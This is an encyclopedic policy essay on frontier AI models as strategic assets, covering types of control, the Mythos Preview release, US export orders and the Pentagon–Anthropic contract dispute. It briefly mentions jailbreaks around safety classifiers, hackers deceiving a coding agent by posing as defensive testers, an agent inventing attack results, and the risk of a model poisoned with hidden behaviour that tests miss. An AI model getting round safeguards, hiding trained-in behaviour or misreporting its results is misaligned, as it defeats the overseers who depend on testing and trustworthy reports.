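# AI as a strategic resource: how states and firms dispute control over frontier models

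## Frontier models and what it means to control one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models write software, answer scientific questions, work through long office tasks on their own and find security flaws in other programs. Private companies build and run nearly all of them. During 2025 and 2026, governments began to treat the models as strategic assets to secure, keep from rivals and perhaps take over. The Pentagon moved to exclude the American developer Anthropic from its supply chain in a dispute over permitted uses of the company's models. The US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models for part of June 2026, and China has drafted export controls on its own models.

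Everyone in these disputes talks about control, but they mean different things by it. A company can control a model by writing its terms of use, and the owner of the servers it runs on can control it by switching them off. A thief with a copy of the model file also controls it in a way.

Under the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order changes only the label. Its full text, as printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, keeps the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves older regulations and contracts unchanged. The federal term does not mean what researchers usually mean by "superintelligence", which is a machine far more capable than any human.

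### How companies make and serve a model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights are set through training rather than by hand. During training, the network makes predictions about an enormous body of data, such as which word comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights hold what the network has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, specialised labour and computing power, or compute.

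Before releasing the raw network as a product, the developer trains it further to behave as an assistant and refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes both stages of training, as well as a "helpful only" version without any safeguards, which the company uses in some of its tests. A developer's safeguards therefore restrict its customers, but the developer itself can use the same model without them, as could anyone who took the file containing that version.

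Running a question through a model's weights to produce an answer is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but the total compute for inference grows with the size of the model and the number of copies running, and popular services have millions of users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that most AI compute already went to inference.

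Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, through an API. The model runs on the provider's servers and only its answers are sent back, so customers never receive the weights. This gives the provider a great deal of power, since it can log what users ask, refuse requests, or close accounts. For example, requests to Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are screened by separate AI systems called classifiers. When these detect hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers to copy part of its ability), a weaker model replies instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

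Safeguards of this sort can fail. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general way round the classifiers, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute then made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely.

Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone can then download the model and run it where the developer cannot monitor its use. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

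### Who makes them, and on whose machines

According to Epoch AI's capabilities index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the National Law Review, counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones, and no more than eight from any other country.

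Five American developers had the most compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures it in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The median estimates are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The order at the top is uncertain, because DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

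OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Google both competes with Anthropic and rents hardware to it. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's rough shares. Much of the rest runs recommender systems or cloud services for other firms. Many organisations without a frontier model could run one if they had the weights.

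### Why weights travel and chips do not

A model's weights are stored as data, and a trillion of them at one byte each would fill one terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive. Copying the file doesn't deprive the original holder of it, so both parties can run the model at once. Economists call this property non-rivalry. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, warned in 2024 that whoever compromises the weights gets "direct access to the crown jewels" of a developer's work.

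A chip can be in only one place at a time. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models because outsiders can detect and count it, its owner can keep others from using it, and only a few companies can make it. Large fleets of chips can be detected by their size alone. OpenAI's fleet had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI equates to the power demand of about 1.5 million American homes.

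A company can keep its model's weights on a few secured servers, but the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consider the know-how much harder to contain for that reason. A developer also needs this know-how to build its next model, and someone who steals the weights can learn only some of it from them.

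The stolen copy ages, too. For language models between 2012 and 2023, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If an ability takes compute $C$ to train today, then after $t$ months it takes

$$C \times 2^{-t/8},$$

or roughly a third of $C$ after one year and an eighth after two. If that trend has continued, a set of weights is worth most in the months just after training, and a rival who fails to steal it can train an equivalent later for much less.

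### Six kinds of control

The table lists six kinds of control and who usually holds each. A closed model is one that customers can reach only through the provider's service.

| Control over | What the holder can do | Usual holder, closed model | Usual holder, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Grant or refuse chips, power, data and staff | Chip makers, cloud companies, the developer | The same in training; afterwards, anyone with enough chips |
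| Weights | Copy, alter and run the model | The developer | Anyone who downloads them |
| Access | Admit users and cut them off | The developer and its cloud partners | Nobody |
| Permitted uses | Forbid some uses by contract, block some by safeguards | The developer | The developer on paper, through a licence |
| Release | Decide whether, when and in what form a new model goes out | The developer | The developer, once |
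| Ownership and profit | Collect the returns, usually choose the management | Shareholders | Shareholders |

Release, the decision to make a new model available at all, is easy to confuse with access, which the provider can continue to widen or restrict afterwards. Once the provider publishes the weights, it loses that control over access.

In an ordinary month, one company holds most of what is in the middle column, and the distinctions matter only when somebody interferes. If an intelligence service stole the weights of the best model in the world but its country had few advanced chips, it could run some copies, perhaps enough for a team of hackers. It could not put the model into every ministry and factory, because inference for a whole economy takes a large fleet of chips. The value of the theft would therefore depend on how many copies the thief needed to run.

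A company might own a model, hold its weights and rent all the chips it wants, but still be unable to serve the model if its government forbids foreign use and the company cannot tell which customers are foreign. Anthropic was in nearly this position in June 2026.

Suppose a defence ministry installs a model on its own secure servers, under a contract that rules out mass surveillance. The ministry has the model's weights and the chips to run it, and the developer cannot see what officials type. The contract forbids mass surveillance but does not physically prevent it. However, the developer also trained the model to refuse some requests, and that training is part of the weights, so the model may refuse to help with surveillance even when the developer cannot see the request. Contract terms of this kind were at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

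Owning part of a developer can give little control over its model. A government could buy a tenth of the company, collect the dividends and have no say in what the model does. The United States already has a similar holding in the chip maker Intel, with about 9.9% of the common stock and no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A cloud company that owns no shares in the developer could stop the model by ending the lease on the servers that run it.

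Governments' tools give them control that is just as partial. An export order on a model restricts who can access it, a procurement contract governs how it is used, and a chip rule controls the hardware needed to build and run it. Even if a government nationalised a developer outright, it would gain the shares and the model weights, but the chips would still belong to the company that rents them out, and the researchers could resign.

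### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The Pentagon's dispute, which came to a head in February 2026, was about how frontier models could be used. Governments took up the questions of release and access that spring, after one company made a decision about its own product.

On 24 February Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. It had never taken this precaution before. In tests the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and it could do so without human steering. Anthropic decided against a general release, though the *System Card* states that the company's written safety policy did not require this.

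Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, would instead use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a model as good. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic limited use to cybersecurity and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

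The announcement gave three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had sat for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. In the third, the model chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Maintainers have since patched all of these, which makes them better evidence than the total Anthropic later reported, 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws across more than 1,000 open-source projects, which was the model's own estimate.

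Anthropic had thus used its control over release, access and permitted uses all at once, on a model of obvious military interest. It was in talks with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, and it argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Someone who took the danger seriously could ask why a private company should decide who gets such a model. A bank in Frankfurt or São Paulo could complain that an American competitor was patching first. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that access later widened to several hundred infrastructure organisations worldwide. The White House had already set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release on 2 June, focused on hacking ability.

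Mythos Preview is Anthropic's April model. On 9 June the company launched an upgrade in two forms that share one underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has the full safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for approved organisations and has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) mistakenly call the April model "Mythos 5" and treat Fable 5 as a later revision of it. The error matters because the Commerce Department's export order, issued three days after the June launch, applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

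## What makes a resource strategic, and whether frontier AI qualifies

People now often call frontier models strategic. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) write that advanced AI has gone from commercial software to technology that people view as a national asset. In July 2026, Fried wrote for the Hudson Institute, a Washington policy institute, that political leaders treat the models the same way. Both are describing an attitude that any industry wanting a subsidy has a reason to encourage. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, complained that people use the word "strategic" to advance their own agendas, and proposed a test for when it applies.

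### Importance, externality and confinement

Ding and Dafoe's test multiplies three factors:

$$\text{strategic level} = \text{importance} \times \text{externality} \times \text{confinement}$$

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so that buyers and sellers have no reason to take it into account. Confinement is how far that externality stays inside one nation instead of reaching its rivals too. (Ding and Dafoe's own word for this factor is "nationalization", which here has nothing to do with public ownership.)

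Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on one of them isn't strategic, however high it scores on the other two. Machine guns are the standard example. Every army needs them, but plenty of factories make them and defence ministries order as many as they need. Machine guns are therefore important but not strategic, because there is no neglected benefit for a special policy to capture. Parts of government can also neglect benefits to each other. For example, an air force that buys engines for its own planes may ignore the value to the navy of keeping the engine maker in business.

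Externalities of this kind arise in three main ways, which Ding and Dafoe call the cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics.

Under the cumulative logic, success builds on itself and latecomers face high barriers. A new jet engine takes years and a great deal of money to develop, and engineers learn much of what they need by building the previous one. A company that looks only at its own returns may leave the business, and its country then can't easily get back in.

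The infrastructure logic covers assets whose benefits spread through the whole economy or military. A power company earns far less from electricity than electricity is worth to a country's factories, hospitals and railways. Economists call such an asset a general-purpose technology. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding suggests that one can be roughly recognised by asking whether advances in AI change the car industry more than advances in cars change AI.

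A dependency is a supply that somebody else can cut off. Before 1914 Germany imported nitrates from Chile for fertiliser and explosives, and the British navy stopped the shipments when war came. Each German importer had sensibly bought the cheapest nitrate available, and none had a reason to pay extra for a supply that would survive a blockade.

The same asset can be strategic to two countries for opposite reasons. Frontier models matter to the United States because it can spread them through its own economy and refuse them to others. They matter to Germany because it could suddenly lose access to them.

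### Valuable, dual-use and dangerous things

An asset isn't strategic just because it is valuable or has both civilian and military uses ("dual-use"). A film studio can be worth billions, but its owners collect most of the value and look after it without help from the state. Lorries, steel and weather forecasts are all dual-use, but nearly every country can get them.

Danger is harder to separate from strategic importance. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains conflicting views on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people. A model that could find an enemy's submarines would be strategic, because one state's gain would be the other's loss. If a model could instead help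 any small group make a pathogen, Washington and Beijing would both be worse off, and neither would gain by racing to build it. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a fear of this second kind, that powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware will erode the state's monopoly on violence.

Governments often mix the two. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, repeat reports that a jailbreak exposing hacking abilities prompted the US export order of June 2026. A jailbreak is dangerous whoever uses it, including an American criminal, but the order distinguished between users by nationality.

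### Four older cases and three parts of AI

The factors have no agreed units, so the scores below are rough judgements. A frontier model, the chips used to train it and the people who build it are scored as separate assets.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | High | High | Medium: many countries export it |
| Enriched uranium | High | High | High: few plants, easy to guard |
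| Encryption software, 1990s | High | Medium | Very low: anyone could copy it |
| Satellite navigation | High | High | High until rivals launched their own |
| Frontier model | High | High | Medium, and short-lived |
| Advanced AI chips | High | High | High, but within a group of allies |
| AI researchers | High | High | Low: they can leave |

Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in oil. Extracting it takes capital and long experience, whole economies run on it, and suppliers can embargo it, as Arab producers did in 1973. Oil ranks below the top of the scale because an importer that loses one supplier can usually buy from another at a higher price.

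Enriched uranium ranks among the most strategic resources. The ore is fairly common, but raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction takes large, specialised plants, which a state can fence off and inspectors can visit. If a rival state got a bomb, the harm would extend beyond the private company that sold it the uranium.

In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from gaining secure communications. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, the industry lobbied against the rules, and Washington had largely dismantled them by 2000. Encryption was as important as the government had thought, but export controls could not confine it because a foreign programmer with a textbook could write the same software.

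The United States could confine satellite navigation for a time. It deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China then together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Europe built Galileo despite being an American ally, because it couldn't be sure that the GPS signal would always be available. A resource's score for confinement therefore holds only for a period, and using the power to withhold the resource tends to shorten that period.

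*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws a much stronger lesson from history: governments have taken authority over every dual-use technology that materially changed the balance of state power. This would imply that they will eventually control frontier models too. But the paper limits its claim to "national security applications", which makes it close to a truism. US agencies choose the encryption that protects their own secrets, and the US military built GPS, but anyone can use strong encryption without US government permission, and phones can navigate by Europe's Galileo satellites. The historical record is much stronger evidence that states take authority over what their own forces use than that they take authority over what everyone else has.

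Of the three parts of AI, chips are the most like uranium, because they are physical objects and very few factories can make the best ones. Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in chips, as in oil. However, no country controls the whole supply chain. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the United States and China rely on foreign suppliers for advanced lithography (printing circuits onto silicon) and on Taiwan for fabrication. American control over chips therefore depends partly on allies' cooperation.

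A frontier model is easier to withhold than encryption was in the 1990s, because the weights can stay on a few guarded servers and the provider can refuse customers. Yet companies sell access to most of the world, and a rival can later train an equally capable model for less money. In 2020, Ding and Dafoe judged AI strategic mainly under the infrastructure logic, meaning that most of its value to a country would come from wide use.

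The other two logics look stronger now than they did then. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. This growth supports the cumulative logic, although a Google memo leaked in 2023 argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" to keep competitors out. The June 2026 order demonstrated the dependency logic to the foreign customers who lost access.

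People are the hardest of the three to confine. A researcher who changes employers takes know-how that the old employer paid for, so the externality is large, and the new employer may be abroad. A state can attract researchers but cannot keep them without closing its borders. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski quote. The June order was meant to confine the model, but it at first applied to foreign researchers inside American laboratories and so could have driven away some of the people who build the next one. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* called the inclusion of these researchers a paradox, because American leadership in AI had drawn on global talent.

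### The argument for state control

The idea that governments should control advanced AI predates the cases of 2026. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that AI was a strategic technology that needed government oversight, investment and control in national security applications. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the idea famous in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that the US government would eventually run a national project to build superintelligence. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and expects government control to grow through smaller steps, such as procurement, export controls and equity stakes.

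Behind most versions there is an argument with four premises:

1. Frontier models give the state that has them a large advantage in power.
2. The market will not protect that advantage.
3. The state can withhold the advantage from its rivals.
4. The state would hold the models better than the firms do.

The first three correspond to importance, externality and confinement. The fourth has no counterpart in the formula, so a high score cannot establish it. Ding and Dafoe themselves warn that calling an asset strategic does not justify an industrial policy for it.

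The argument needs all four premises to be true, so someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure of the whole argument ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). The first three premises are empirical, and the relevant evidence includes tests of hacking ability, companies' security records and the time rivals take to catch up. The fourth is only partly empirical, because evidence can show how well governments run such things but not who has the right to decide.

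### Power from having a model, and power from using it

In *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who had served on OpenAI's board told a subcommittee that frontier AI is an especially important part of the field strategically. The researcher's reason was that the companies at the frontier are trying to build AI as capable as human experts. A country with such a system could get more engineering, analysis or weapons design done by running it on more chips.

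There is already evidence from hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model of eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite both findings, add that the 2025 campaign achieved only a few successful intrusions and that the agent sometimes invented results, which the hackers had to check by hand.

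Ding's later work is the best-known challenge to this premise. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Ding argues that economic power is the most useful kind because a state can convert it into military strength. Ding (2024) argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* that economic power comes more from diffusion, the spread of a technology through ordinary firms, than from inventing it first. The book behind that essay, which Meacci (2025) reviews in *Technology and the rise of great powers*, tests the claim on three industrial revolutions. In the second, German firms led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and training large numbers of mechanical engineers. In *China vs. USA* (2026), a newspaper interview, Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades to settle the AI contest as well.

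The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the technology itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI, like electricity, will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Narayanan told Persuasion in July 2026 that this would take decades, not months or years. Four months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still consider human and organisational change the main limit. A critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but thinks "normal" is the wrong word because AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

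The strength of the diffusion argument depends on the kind of power in question. Raising a country's productivity requires millions of firms to reorganise their work, so a lead of a few months at the frontier probably counts for little. An intelligence agency that wants to break into foreign networks needs one model, a supply of chips and a modest staff, and it doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. So the first premise looks strongest for espionage and sabotage and weakest for economic dominance, at least until AI systems can do much of the reorganising themselves.

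### What a company has reason to protect

A company that loses its weights to a thief loses sales. Its country may also lose a military lead, a loss the company doesn't bear. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and the rest of the country $40 billion, and a security measure would cut the chance of theft by five percentage points. The measure is worth up to $0.5 billion to the developer and up to $2.5 billion to the country as a whole. If it costs $1 billion, a developer that considers only its own interests won't buy it, although the country would be better off if it did.

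War on the Rocks (2025) argues that rival intelligence services already target the leading laboratories as strategic sites, while their own government treats them as commercial ventures. Rules that require companies to publish their safety practices won't prevent espionage, though they may be sensible. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the laboratories commercially fragile because they borrow far more than they earn, and a loss of market confidence could force a developer's sale.

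Companies have strong reasons of their own to guard a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they sometimes do more than their own rules require. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though its written safety policy did not require it to. But a competitor with an equally capable model could have released that model the next day.

The better objection is that the second premise, even if entirely true, may justify only better security. The government could fix the market failure without taking over the model or deciding who may use it. In the example above, it could pay $0.6 billion of the cost, which would give the developer reason to buy the measure. It could also require the measure by law or lend the company counter-intelligence officers.

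### Keeping a model from a rival

In June 2026, the United States shut off a model with an order that took effect within days, faster than any customer could arrange a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski connect this with the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed that a state at the hub of an economic network can cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman studied financial messaging and the internet. In frontier AI, the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that run them.

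Supporters of state control often compare AI with nuclear technology, which can power a city or destroy one and which states tightly control. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made that comparison in a Singapore newspaper in May 2026. Two months later, *Who should own AI?* in The Business Times replied that a government can fence off a reactor but not code and know-how, which are already spread across thousands of researchers and millions of laptops. The reply is right about know-how and older models. Its argument is weaker for the newest closed models, whose weights are not on anyone's laptop. For those models, the issue is how many months pass before a rival has an equally good one.

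Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) objects to making security depend on withholding models at all, because nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint with nothing behind it if it fails. They favour building resilience through many separate defences across society. The two approaches can work together, though. Project Glasswing withheld a model so that defenders could patch their software first, and a few months' delay is enough for that if they use the time.

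A bigger difficulty for this premise is that cutting off customers does not necessarily cut off rivals. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers of 2025 reached Anthropic's agent through ordinary commercial accounts and told it they were doing defensive testing. An order barring foreigners stops a hospital in Munich that obeys the rules, but it may not stop a hacker who lies about being foreign. China also has its own frontier developers. As with GPS, allies may be the first to feel a cut-off, which would give them a reason to build or buy an alternative.

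### Whether the state would hold it better

Voters can dismiss a government but have no say over the board of an AI company. OpenAI accepts in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further, wondering aloud whether AGI would be better built as a government project, though he doubts that will happen on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

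The companies may have other motives. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of inviting state involvement to shed legal liabilities. Karp is not neutral, since Palantir sells to the same government.

*National Security Case for AI* (2024) argues on security grounds for publicly owned computing, data and models, and for regulating private firms as if they were utilities. It contends that dependence on unregulated national champions is itself a risk, and disputes the belief that America must leave its biggest technology companies alone or lose to China. Its proposal supports some state ownership, whereas OpenAI's principle supports only state regulation, which can leave the models in private hands.

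Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market policy institute, made the opposing case in June 2026. He expects that under government ownership, even a partial stake, officials would pick winners and slow experimentation, while firms would try to please politicians instead of customers. He also expects the United States to lose the private-sector dynamism that put it ahead, and argues that a government with influence over a model could shape what the public learns from it.

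The examples are mostly from older industries. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the federal board that regulated airline routes and prices, concluded that the board had come to serve the airlines and helped abolish it. More recently, the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The steel case is more worrying for AI because it shows a government using a stake it acquired for one purpose to pursue another. A state that took control of a model to protect it from spies might later adjust the model's answers before an election. The airline case is less relevant, since a board that sets fares for an entire industry has little in common with an agency that guards a few sets of weights.

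Critics also point to the Atomic Energy Commission, which in 1946 took over the plants, laboratories and staff of the American bomb project. An opinion piece excerpted by OODA Loop calls it a cautionary tale because the commission put weapons ahead of cheap electricity. But the government mainly wanted weapons from it. The precedent suggests that a state can control a strategic technology effectively for military ends, and that civilian uses suffer when it does. If Ding is right that national power comes from spreading AI through the economy, a state that controlled AI this way would give up much of that power.

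State control would also change how rivals behave. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that if the United States treats frontier AI only as something to deny China, Beijing will see every tie between a lab and the US government as containment, and may suspect that even safety standards are meant to shut it out. China would then have more reason to steal the models or tighten control over its own developers.

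## Who decides how a model is used: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In the winter of 2025–26, the argument over whether companies or the state should control frontier models turned into a practical dispute over who decides which tasks a customer may give a model it already has.

The Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wanted its AI contracts to permit "all lawful uses", with no limits from the vendor beyond those set by law. Anthropic would accept this clause if it excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The two sides were closer than their public statements suggested. Anthropic's usage policy for the military already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, according to the Northern District of California's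 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. The Pentagon's counter-intelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI won contracts of the same size. But in February 2026 Claude was still the only model from the four companies running on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir. Both exclusions had been in Anthropic's terms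 throughout, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern that they made the company a security risk.

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions in the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform. From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft clauses. The emails, which are mostly polite, became public in court on 30 June (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic*). Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law did not address this. He also thought Claude could not yet be trusted to run lethal weapons on its own. He presented the limits on both uses as based on knowledge of how the models fail, and more than once he offered to help the Pentagon move to another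 supplier.

Both sides were hardening their public positions. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. In a speech that month, quoted in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), he rejected models with "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". The same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons within democracies.

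Also in January, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela, reportedly with some help from Claude. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in the raid, and that a Palantir executive took the question for disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern. Michael later described what seems to be the same exchange in a court declaration, but the evidence there does not show whether the employee was asking about the model's competence or the morality of the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to the use. The episode is very weak evidence of hostility, but it is easy to see why it bothered the military, because a supplier that asked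 about this raid might raise questions before a future one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. On 26 February, Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

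### The bans and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

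OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that soon leaked. A senior Pentagon official told CBS News that xAI had already agreed to classified use of its model Grok and that other companies were close to agreeing. The Pentagon therefore had, or would soon have, alternatives to Anthropic.

The paperwork came after the announcement. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received two letters invoking different statutes on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. Michael kept negotiating even after his memo called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I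 think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. The company estimated that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. It sued in two courts on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California suspended the bans challenged in her court.

Two weeks later Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. According to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using the model in about mid-April. Senior White House officials discussed further collaboration with Amodei on 17 April. Lin treated all this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, and the government offered no explanation. One possible explanation is that an agency could reasonably accept a risk in a tool that looks for software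 flaws and refuse the same risk in a system that aims missiles. But Hegseth and Trump had made no such distinction when they banned everything Anthropic makes.

### Whether Anthropic can alter a model after delivery

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government did not dispute evidence before the Northern District of California that this is impossible. If it were possible, it would justify much of what followed.

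Anthropic trains a model and delivers it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the department then test it on prompts that resemble real tasks, while Anthropic only answers questions. Once the department approves the model, the weights stay fixed, and Anthropic cannot access the model, read the prompts or shut it off. It also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, because each new version is a newly trained model that must pass the same tests before it replaces the old one. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce the two contractual exclusions on the Pentagon's own systems.

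The government gave up the claim of a remote switch within weeks. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by training in hidden behaviour that the Pentagon's tests would miss. This is a reasonable technical concern, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, and tests show only how the model behaves on the prompts that the testers thought to try. But the concern applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company. The Pentagon can also decline a new version it distrusts and keep the old one, though its model would then fall behind.

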